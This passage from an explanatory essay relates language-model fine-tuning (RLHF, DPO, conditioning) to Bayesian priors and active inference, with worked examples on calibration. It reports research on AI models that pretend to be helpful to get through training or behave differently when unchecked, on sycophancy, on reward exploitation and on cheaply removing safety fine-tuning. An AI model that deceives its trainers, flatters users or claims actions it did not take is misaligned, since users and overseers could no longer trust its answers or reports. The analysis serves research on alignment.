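They also describe a form of training that avoids the problem. The model makes its own choice, an expert then reveals the right choice for that situation, and training penalizes the model more the less probability it had given the expert's choice. This needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to the model's mistakes. Learning the same behavior from recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem, because once the model departs from the recorded actions, the demonstrations don't show what the expert would have done.

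Reinforcement learning doesn't build in this mistake, because it scores a policy by the consequences of the agent's own actions. Rewarding correct answers would discourage a model from guessing and then treating its guess as established. So fine-tuning on a model's own outputs can do at least one thing that imitating more text does not.

### Labeling good and bad text in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied conditioning on good outcomes to pretraining. They used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence, or every line of code, in the training data. They put a special "good" token before each one that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained networks to predict the marked text in the usual way. To generate text, they started with the "good" token.

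The networks were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training data. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. In the first task, ordinary pretraining produced text with an average probability of 0.0141 of being offensive, according to the classifier that had also labeled the training data. Pretraining with tokens marking those labels reduced this to 0.0011, and it was still falling when training ended.

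Filtering out the bad text instead also worked well, and did better than the tokens on code style. But on two of the three tasks it moved the network furthest from GPT-3, which the researchers used as a rough standard of general ability. A network trained with tokens still learns from offensive text, because it has to predict what follows the "bad" token. These networks did slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on a programming test. Their output was somewhat less varied, though none of the methods came close to causing a collapse in variety.

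Reward-weighted regression, one of the weaker methods, is relevant to the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning because its target has the same form as π*. It multiplies each segment's contribution to the training loss by exp(r/β), so a network that minimized this loss would match the training text reweighted, segment by segment, by exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues tuned β, but the method reduced bad text only slightly and considerably weakened general ability, so a target with the right form was evidently not enough. The reward for the first task was minus the probability that a sentence is offensive, so at β = 1 a certainly offensive sentence would keep 37% of the weight of a harmless one. Conditioning on the "good" token distinguishes much more sharply between offensive and harmless text.

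The researchers then tested whether the tokens are needed from the start of training. They trained networks normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and added the tokens for the remainder. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tokens throughout, 0.0018 with tokens for the last half and 0.0023 with tokens for the last tenth. They also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad output, in ten rounds of increasing pressure. On personal information, a network trained with tokens throughout did as badly after ten rounds as a fine-tuned one did after one, but its output was still getting worse when the test stopped.

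The experiment shows that a predictor can learn to model bad text and still avoid writing it. It does not show that conditioning beats fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues tried such fine-tuning but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, a follow-up by the developers of Google's PaLM 2 got good results on offensive text with only a fraction of the data labeled.

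### Predicting people who have goals

A network can write polite text after a "good" token without having a preference for politeness. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern how people behave without sharing their aims. A network trained only to predict can produce text by a character with any goal, but that goal belongs to the character and disappears when a new prompt replaces the character.

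Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a more moderate position, based on a survey of experiments. A document's author usually had goals and beliefs, and a model can infer them from the text so far to predict how it continues. Andreas argues that language models do represent these goals and beliefs, though unreliably, and that the representations shape later text as a person's intentions shape their writing. This makes a model a building block for a system that acts intentionally, but leaves open whether the model has intentions of its own.

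Ross Nordby, who writes as porby, argued in online posts from 2023 that this can be an advantage for safety. An ideal predictor has no preferences about the state of the world that hold regardless of its input. Its training rewards accurate prediction given a context, so whether it pursues a goal depends on that context. If a developer can supply the right conditions, the system can do useful work without acquiring a goal that it pursues in every context. The argument is about ideal predictors, and a trained network may not be one. A predictor with no lasting goal of its own can still do harm if its context leads it to predict what a harmful agent would do.

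In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss this possibility at length. They think large language models can be well understood as predictive models of the world, though they are unsure whether this is the best framework for fine-tuned ones. They argue that a model cannot simulate an author alone, because what people write depends on their surroundings. It also has to represent some of the world and how events there become text on the internet and then training data. They compare this process to a camera, and say the model predicts only what the camera will show.

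Hubinger and colleagues also assume that an ideal predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not use early outputs to make later text easier to predict. If this assumption holds, a predictor, unlike an active inference agent, does not act to make its predictions come true.

Since the model predicts text, we can condition it only on text. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a research organization, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. It had predicted a document that claims to solve the problem, which is easier to write than an actual solution.

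Conditioning on unusually good text can also make it more likely that an AI wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by human masters, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Suppose one document in a thousand on some subject comes from an AI, and that an AI produces an outstanding one 20% of the time, while a person does so one time in 10,000. If we condition on the document being outstanding, the probability that an AI wrote it is about two-thirds. The better the text we ask for, the more likely the model is to predict what an AI would write, and that AI might not be trustworthy.

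Hubinger and colleagues report a small sign of this. A GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland article about the future of AI that ended by naming an AI writer as its author. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have biased the model toward describing itself as an AI. They also consider a model that infers it is predicting its own output. Any continuation would then be a correct prediction, so accuracy would no longer constrain what the model writes.

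### Which condition fine-tuning selects

Fine-tuning on a reward may impose a condition that, unlike a prompt, nobody has written down. According to what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a network trained this way is still a predictor, but it now predicts text under some condition that earns a high reward. The alternative is that training has turned it into an agent that pursues reward or some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and give two ways it could fail.

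One argument is that a base model must represent how people plan toward their goals in order to predict them. Fine-tuning for helpfulness might at first select predictions of a helpful character. Further training could then remove the rest of the character but keep the planning, which would now directly produce the network's own outputs.

The other argument concerns how much a network has to store. A prompt supplies its condition from outside the network, but a fine-tuned network has to store the condition in its parameters, and a full description of a good assistant could be long. An agent with some simple goal could instead work out what its trainers want each time and comply in order to get through training. If training favors networks that are simpler to specify, it might favor such an agent. Both arguments are about what could happen, and Hubinger and colleagues did no experiment to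 measure how often either outcome occurs.

They think a KL penalty would help, citing Korbak and colleagues' proof that the optimal policy under the penalty is a Bayesian posterior. But the proof is about the probabilities of texts and doesn't cover how a network computes them. A conditioned predictor and a reward-seeking agent could give the same replies to every training prompt. The penalty also discourages changes that would make the network worse at predicting other text, which works against the first route to failure, but only on the prompts where the developer applies it.

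Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may fit more than one condition. Hubinger and colleagues list several for a helpfulness reward, including "This is a very helpful AI", "The following text is helpful" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Suppose the base model gives sincere helpers 99 times the probability of pretenders, and both write equally good replies during training. Each reward multiplies the weight of both by the same factor, so the odds remain 99 to 1 however long training continues. To tell them apart, we would need prompts on which a pretender would behave differently, such as ones suggesting that nobody will check the answer.

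## Beliefs and preferences in one distribution, from 2023

A fine-tuned model has a single set of probabilities, which combines the base model's predictions of what people write with what the reward favors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this fact. The paper begins by distinguishing what a model knows from what it asserts. In its example, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not present it as true in half of its answers. A base model that imitates people might do that. Fine-tuning can correct the answers, but it changes the same probabilities that previously reflected how common the belief was.

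### Solving for the reward

For a given prompt, the target distribution over replies is π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. If we take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange, we get the reward:

r(x) = β log( π*(x) / π0(x) ) + β log Z

Calculating Z is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If A and B are replies to the same prompt, β log Z is the same for both and cancels:

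r(A) − r(B) = β log( π*(A) / π0(A) ) − β log( π*(B) / π0(B) )

The right-hand side contains only probabilities from language models. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and adjust it until these differences predict people's choices. The quantity β log(π(x)/π0(x)) is the implicit reward of a reply. For a comparison in which people preferred A to B, the loss is

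loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B))) )

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes its average over a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning. At the start, π equals π0, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The update is larger when the implicit rewards rank the two replies incorrectly. The researchers found that a model could degenerate without this weighting.

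Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the preferences those rewards predict, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one of these equivalent reward functions has the form of an implicit reward. The method can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

They tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. On movie reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The two methods have the same optimum, so the gap in the movie-review test reflects how closely each method approaches it.

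### Rewards for single tokens

DPO compares whole replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what DPO implies for each token. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. The best penalized policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q already includes the penalty's pull toward the base model. A language model also produces its probabilities by exponentiating a raw score for each token. We can therefore treat the scores as Q-values, and *From r to Q* proves that any language model is optimal for some reward.

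Even an untrained network that outputs noise has an implicit reward, so having one is no evidence that a model has preferences. The implicit reward becomes informative when we know which model training started from and can see what changed.

In one test, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed a salary offer of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. They then used a DPO-trained model to calculate the implicit reward of every token. The wrong salary and position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The model had learned which words mattered even though people had only compared whole summaries. The evidence is qualitative and comes from a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

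If the scores represent reward, searching for a more probable reply should also find a better one. The researchers kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step, and this improved win rates by 10 to 15%. When they kept more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often, a common sign that a model is exploiting errors in its reward.

The implicit reward also explains why the probability of a preferred reply often falls during DPO, even though training ranks that reply above its rival. Averaged over the original model's own texts, the implicit reward equals −β D(π0, π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the original model on the preferred replies first, which makes those replies typical of its output. Their average implicit reward then has to fall, and probability moves to replies outside the comparison data.

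### One question, two answers

Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 as the answer to a factual question. Raters favor "yes" by 1 unit of reward, so they choose it 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the reward multiplies the weight of "yes" by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39.

| Answer | Base model | Weight | Product | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.30 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
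| No | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

If we still have the base model, we can recover the reward. The log ratio is 0.93 for "yes" and −1.07 for "no", and multiplying the difference of 2 by β gives the original 1 unit of reward. Without the base model, we have only the tuned model's 0.76 probability of "yes", which many combinations of belief and preference can produce.

| Base model's probability of "yes" | Reward for "yes" relative to "no" | Fine-tuned probability of "yes" |
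| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | −0.52 | 0.76 |

The weights of a fine-tuned model at the optimum give us log π0 + r/β, up to a constant, but not the two terms separately. If we also don't know β, we can't tell a mild preference under a weak penalty from a strong preference under a strong one.

A probability of 0.76 could still be a reasonable belief. If a source that is right 88% of the time told us that the answer is "yes", Bayes' rule would take us from 0.30 to 0.76. Raters who looked up the answer before choosing might be such a source. But if they chose "yes" because it was welcome news, their choice would be no evidence about the answer, and a reasonable estimate would stay at 0.30, even though fine-tuning makes the same change in both cases.

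### What behavior leaves open

Decision theorists knew about this ambiguity long before language models. They call a decision rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* states the complete class theorem, by which any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and possibly for several.

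For example, suppose someone carries an umbrella on a cloudy day. The choice makes sense if they think the chance of rain is 20% and mind getting wet ten times as much as carrying an umbrella, or if they think the chance is 90% and mind getting wet only twice as much.

Active inference removes the choice between these pairs by writing the costs into the prior. That gives a single description of the behavior, but we can't infer from it how much the person expects rain. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that a class of neural networks performs Bayesian inference under some generative model and prior beliefs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but we need other evidence to decide whether that prior describes what the network expects or what it favors.

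Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a stronger conclusion about people. Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't tell from that alone what the person values. They split the person into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including any biases. With a suitable planner, any reward fits any behavior. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well.

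Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the strange ones, because some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In another, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. We can also reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it, and this adds hardly any complexity. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people value or how they plan, and can't derive these from behavior alone.

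Developers have an advantage over this observer because they wrote the training objective, chose β and may have kept the original model. But the log ratio measures only changes from the model they compare against. If that model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, the ratio leaves out every preference that the human demonstrations introduced. Even a base model learned from text by people who wrote what they wanted others to read. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a paper on active inference, describes the prior in this formula as encoding "baseline beliefs or preferences".

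### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

We can test whether a model's probabilities still work as beliefs by comparing them with the facts. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. If the base model in the example is calibrated, the correct answer to about 300 out of a thousand such questions will be "yes", but the fine-tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 76% every time.

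Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which included an early and well-known measurement of calibration, for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

In multiple-choice tests, the whole answer can be a single token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the test to open-ended questions. They sampled many replies to each question and had another language model reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence.

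The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, while instruction-tuned models were not, whatever the style of reply. The researchers attribute the base models' calibration to the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to the answers it rates most likely. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove part of this argument and present the rest as a conjecture with experimental support. Training on a reward doesn't push a model toward calibration in this way, because how much people like an answer can differ from how likely it is to be true.

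Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. The proposed explanation requires a model to predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer, and it may not be able to do this until it has done the reasoning. Poor calibration alone therefore does not prove that a preference has mixed with a belief.

Supervised fine-tuning can change calibration too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 ways of measuring confidence before and after supervised fine-tuning, on six models and three datasets, and found substantial differences. One measure of how well confidence tracked answer quality dropped by up to 0.29 between one pass through the data and the next. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore can't show how much of the damage to calibration came from the reward.

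*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) examined whether answers depend on wording by giving the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 several paraphrases of each question. Pooling answers across paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which was already good on each paraphrase. The chat model's answers varied more with the wording, which makes it harder to treat any one of its probabilities as a settled belief.

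### Rewards for guessing, confidence and agreement

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common ways of scoring models favor confident falsehoods. The researchers asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, its expected score is therefore 0.1 points for guessing and zero for admitting ignorance. If developers optimize for such scores, they make guesses more probable without giving the model any new information about birthdays.

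Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. They expect even a calibrated base model to make errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In those cases, the feedback probably did contain evidence about the truth.

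The reward models used with PPO also often score confident replies higher, whether or not they are correct, according to earlier work described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when it comes from a user. This resembles the error that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own output as evidence.

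A preference for agreement leads to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answers to match what the user believes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, research from 2024 found that RLHF can increase sycophancy. In the yes/no example, this would happen if the 1 unit of reward went to whichever answer the user had endorsed. The model would then give "yes" a probability of 0.76 for a user who thinks the answer is "yes" and 0.05 for a user who thinks it is "no". The base model's estimate is 0.30 in both cases, provided the user's opinion is not evidence.

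If we know that the reward pulls equally hard in both directions, we can recover that estimate without the base model. The odds of "yes" are 3.17 for the first user and 0.058 for the second, and their geometric mean is 0.43, or a probability of 0.30. But this symmetry is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to supply. It would fail if raters also liked "yes" for its own sake, or if the user were an expert whose opinion should count. A base model may also agree with users somewhat, because people in its training text often agree with one another.

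### Getting the belief back

Even if the output mixes belief and preference, the network may still represent the belief internally. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, contain information about whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recover calibrated confidence from the internal states of a fine-tuned one, which suggests that fine-tuning preserves much of the relevant information.

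However, calibrated confidence may not be the earlier belief. A program that reads the internal states could produce good estimates by learning which kinds of question the model often gets wrong. To show that the original 0.30 was still present, researchers would need questions on which the base model was wrong and the raters had shifted the answer in a known direction. They could then check whether the recovered number matched the base model's mistake or the truth.

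Another approach corrects the confidence a network reports without changing the network. *BAS* (2026) used a standard statistical method to replace each level of reported confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy typically fell from 60–90% to low single digits. But a correction that uses only the reported number can't separate a belief from a preference. Suppose the network reports 0.76 for "yes" on a group of questions. For half of them, the base model gave "yes" 0.30 and the raters liked "yes". For the other half, the base model gave "yes" 0.76 and the raters were indifferent. If the base model was calibrated, "yes" is true for 53% of the whole group. Reporting 0.53 for every question would be perfectly calibrated overall, but too high for the first half and too low for the second.

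Further training can make finer distinctions because it can use everything in the question. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and trained it on seven benchmark tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 3.4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on the same data also narrowed the gap, but only because the model got more answers right. Supervised fine-tuning worked best when the labels came from the model's own output. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% with the original labels and rose to 94.6% with the model's own.

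The supervised loss has this effect because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting their true probability. A developer could build the same property into a reward. Suppose a model states a probability that the answer is "yes" and is penalized by the square of its error. If its belief is 0.30, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.30 and 0.42 for stating 0.76. The reward then favors an honest report, so belief and preference no longer conflict for that statement.

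A model can also separate beliefs from preferences in its output by stating its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* notes that several research groups have turned to this method because the probabilities of fine-tuned models are unreliable. One group trained a model to state probabilities that correlated well with its accuracy. A model could then phrase its reply the way raters like and still say that it is only 30% sure. But the stated confidence is also text, so training can distort it in the same way if raters prefer higher numbers. A proper scoring rule prevents this only where someone can check the answer.

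## Fine-tuning described as fixing a model's priors, from 2023

If active inference is right, belief and preference should be hard to separate in people too. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University, made this point in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He said the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default, because the brain uses much the same machinery to form expectations and to act. Someone who hopes to meet a friend may mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. A fine-tuned model makes a comparable error when it overstates the probability of an answer because raters liked it.

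Kulveit and several co-authors have described language models in the theory's terms since 2023. In the interview, Kulveit suggested that fine-tuning fixes some of a model's beliefs.

### From simulators to fixed beliefs

The account first appeared in a forum post by Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. It argues that janus's "simulator" is what neuroscientists already called a generative model. Its translation table matches the next token in the training data to a sensory input, and the training loss to prediction error. Training is then a kind of perception, in which the network changes its model to fit its training text.

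The post also lists three differences, the first being that Janus's account assumes a simulator does not act on the world, whereas an organism does. The second is that an organism keeps learning, while a language model mostly stops when training ends. The third is that people have fixed priors, which the post describes as beliefs that function like wants. Most of the post concerns the first two differences, and it warns that talk of "GPT wanting something" is confusing because the argument doesn't require the model to have intentions. *Predictive Minds*, which Kulveit wrote with Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov, treats each token a model writes as a small action. It mentions RLHF only in passing, as training in which a model's actions influence its reward.

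In the interview, Filan said that pretraining seems to have no counterpart to the optimistic beliefs that make people act in their own interest. Kulveit agreed that a base model has no real equivalent of a fixed prior, though it might implicitly move the world a little closer to what it had learned. But he thought this could change, because "the later stages of the training try to fix some beliefs of the model".

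Filan wondered whether reinforcement learning would mostly change what a model generates without changing its beliefs, then noted that for a language model, generating is predicting. Kulveit replied that fine-tuning gives the model implicit beliefs about what a helpful AI assistant would say, and that its output follows from those beliefs. He linked this to the worry that chatbots will impose their creators' politics on society, since a model with fixed beliefs might pull other text towards those beliefs. He was unsure how good the analogy was and called "fixed prior" a very unfortunate choice of words.

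The fixed-prior reading is close to Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that a fine-tuned model is a predictor under some condition, such as "a helpful assistant wrote this". It adds that the model should keep predicting under that condition even when the evidence goes against it.

### Optimism and bodily signals

Optimism had already come up in the comments on the 2023 post. In a comment included in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus argued that an active inference system that coherently pursues any goal must have something like an optimism bias. It has to predict good futures and then act them out. Without this bias, reducing prediction error would only lead it to make its surroundings more predictable. Janus gave an RLHF-trained model as an example of a predictor with an induced bias, but was unsure where animals get theirs.

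Kulveit replied that janus was exactly right about the bias, and guessed at its source. Some of the brain's inputs come from inside the body and track variables such as temperature, glucose and hormones. Simple animals had circuits for controlling these variables long before large brains evolved. Evolution could then have attached a general-purpose predictor to the old circuits and fixed its expectations for a few inputs at values like "not hungry". Learning would supply the rest. Someone with a fixed expectation of being warm learns that people wear jackets in cold weather, comes to expect to wear one, and so takes one on the way out. Kulveit describes the expectation about the jacket as something between an optimistic belief and a preference.

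*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, also relies on optimistic predictions, which it uses to answer the dark-room problem. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) instead models optimism in the everyday sense, where people overestimate how likely good outcomes are. An agent needs to make that error only if a single distribution has to serve as both its forecast and its goal. This condition holds for a fine-tuned language model but not for Torresan and colleagues' agents, so janus's point applies more directly to the language model.

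Kulveit's explanation is harder to apply to a language model. A cold person's brain receives a temperature reading that contradicts its fixed prior, and keeps receiving it until the person warms up. In RLHF, a program calculates the reward and uses it to adjust the network's parameters. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the program usually stops calculating it after training.

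### A term-by-term translation

The formulas match more closely than the biology. An active inference agent combines its habits with a score for each course of action. If we include a precision, which sets how strongly the scores count, the rule is

probability of a policy = habit × exp(−precision × expected free energy), divided by the sum over all policies

Suppose each policy leads to one known observation, and there is nothing left to learn. The information terms then disappear, and the risk of a policy is minus the log of the preferred probability of its observation. The formula becomes

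probability of a policy ∝ habit × (preferred probability of its observation)^precision

The target distribution for fine-tuning is proportional to π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β). The two expressions are identical if the habit is π0, the log preference is r plus a constant, and the precision is 1/β.

We can check this on the earlier question, where the base model answered "yes" with probability 0.30. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to preferred probabilities of 0.73 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no", a ratio of 2.72. With β at 0.5, the precision is 2, so we square the ratio to get 7.39. Multiplying the base model's odds by 7.39 gives "yes" a probability of 0.76, as before.

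| Fine-tuning | Active inference | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model π0 | Habit | It could also be part of the preference |
| Reward r | Log preference | The reward is for text that the model wrote |
| 1/β | Precision | Developers choose β, often to keep training stable |
| Reply | Policy and observation | An organism's actions and observations are different things |

The second row agrees with Shin and colleagues' result that log preferences act as rewards, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) suggests the same interpretation. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), designers also substitute rewards for log preferences in practice, because preferences over complex observations are hard to specify and a reward function is often already available. On the third row, Korbak already calls β a temperature,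 which is the inverse of a precision. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares β to the parameter in economists' logit models that controls how concentrated a person's choices are.

The two theories swap the roles of "prior" and "evidence". Korbak and colleagues interpret the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Torresan and colleagues build their agents' preferences into the prior over policies, and the evidence is how well each policy fits what the agent has observed so far. Multiplication gives the same answer in either order, so we can't tell from the formula which factor is the prior and which is the evidence.

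The penalized objective can also be translated into active inference in a second way. It equals a constant minus β D(π, π*), so training minimizes this divergence. If we treat the whole target distribution π* as the preferred distribution over texts, the divergence is the risk term from active inference. The base model's expectations are then part of the preference rather than a separate habit. This is the version that fits the single target distribution of Hafner and colleagues.

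### Habit or preference

Both translations treat the reply as an observation. In active inference, an observation is what the world returns after the agent acts, and it may not be what the agent wanted. The usual RLHF episode ends when a reward model scores the reply, without the world returning any observation.

As a model writes, its own words become part of its input. But a program draws those words from the model's own probabilities, so they can't be evidence that an action failed. *Predictive Minds* compares this mixing of outputs with inputs to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

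A puzzle from the interview shows why the distinction matters. Filan asked why a person who strongly predicts seeing a cup in their hand doesn't simply look at a photograph of their hand holding one. Kulveit answered that such convincing photographs are rare. He pointed to experiments in which people come to treat a rubber hand as their own when an experimenter touches it and their hidden real hand at the same time. If convincing fakes were easy to make, he said, people might fall for them more often. A model with a preference about its own text can always produce the fake itself. If it prefers to observe "Your file is now saved", it can write that sentence without saving the file.

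Fine-tuning on single replies therefore seems to give a model something closer to a habit than to a preference over outcomes. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, regardless of their consequences. This is an argument from definitions, not an experimental finding. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents with learned world models, similarly describes a trained policy network as supplying an agent's "habit prior", but it doesn't discuss RLHF. Filan's first reaction, that reinforcement learning would mostly affect generation, also fits this view. Kulveit doesn't distinguish between habits and preferences over outcomes.

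Suppose that when people ask for help with a broken router, a base model lists the usual reset steps half the time and asks which router they have the other half. One developer trains it on ratings of the text, with the steps scoring 1 higher than the question and β at 0.5. Another trains the same base model on whether the router works afterwards, with a reward of 1 for success and β at 0.25. Listing the steps succeeds 90% of the time, while asking succeeds 40% of the time because many people give up.

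The manufacturer then changes its routers so that the steps no longer work, and the prompt includes a notice about this. The table shows the probability that the optimal model lists the steps, assuming that the notice doesn't affect the first developer's reward model's scores.

| Training signal | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the text | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Whether the router works | 0.88 | 0.17 |

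The assumption about the notice matters because a reward model takes the prompt as input along with the reply, and attentive raters would mark down steps that can't work. Training on their ratings would then produce a habit that depends on the situation and could look just like a preference for working routers in familiar situations. The difference would appear only where the raters had failed to anticipate the consequences.

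One objection to the argument is that people can care about how they act apart from the results, as when someone refuses to lie even though a lie would help. We might call this a preference or a principle, and a trained tendency towards honest replies could resemble it. In active inference it would still count as a prior over actions, so this part of the dispute is about terminology.

The other, more serious objection is that a network might earn high ratings by predicting how raters will react and writing whatever pleases them. It would then be pursuing approval, much like the predictor that turns into an agent in Hubinger and colleagues' account. The mapping describes what the objective specifies, but a network could satisfy that objective by planning.

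### Training for outcomes

To install a preference over outcomes, developers would first have to reward something the model receives after it responds, such as a test result or the user's next message. Kulveit suggested something of this kind in his reply to janus, guessing that an aligned assistant would have fixed priors about the user liking the results. Whether the user likes them is an observation the user supplies, and the assistant can be wrong about it.

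In the training data, the same reply would also have to succeed in some cases and fail in others, for reasons the model can find in its input. If the reset steps always worked, a habit of listing them would get as much reward as a preference for working routers.

Developers could also show the model its reward. Torresan and colleagues note that active inference researchers who work with complex environments often include the reward among the agent's observations and treat it as the preferred observation. The agent would then receive any mismatch between the preferred and actual reward as input. This risks making the agent prefer the signal to whatever it was meant to measure, as in Filan's photograph example.

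Even a network trained on outcomes may learn only a well-informed habit. In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, a planner evaluates its world model thousands of times before each step, while a policy network acts after a single pass. Training pushes the network towards the probabilities that planning with expected free energy would give. Such a network stores the results of past evaluations, and it may respond badly if an action starts to have an effect that training never covered.

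Keeping the preference as a separate component would avoid this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* contrasts two approaches. RLHF embeds a particular reward in the generator, while the alternative samples several candidates from the base model and uses a scorer to select one. The developer can then change which candidate is selected by replacing the scorer, without retraining. Most such scorers still evaluate only the text of a reply. A closer match to active inference would have the model predict the consequences of each candidate reply and the scorer compare those predictions with a preferred outcome.

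Agents can also learn preferences instead of being given them. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe Pepper, a method that lets an agent develop preferences by interacting with its environment, without external reward. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, tested learned preferences in a simulated environment that contained holes and a Frisbee. The agents started with no preference among outcomes and, depending on what they observed, could come to seek the Frisbee or the holes. Familiarity determines which preferences the method produces, so a developer who wanted a helpful assistant would have to control what it became familiar with.

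### A prior that is cheap to remove

In the interview, Filan objected that fine-tuning is too easy to reverse. Users can often get around it with a well-chosen prompt, and he cited another guest's finding that undoing safety fine-tuning costs less than $100, even for very large models. It would be surprising if fixed priors fundamental to a model's behavior were so easy to add and remove.

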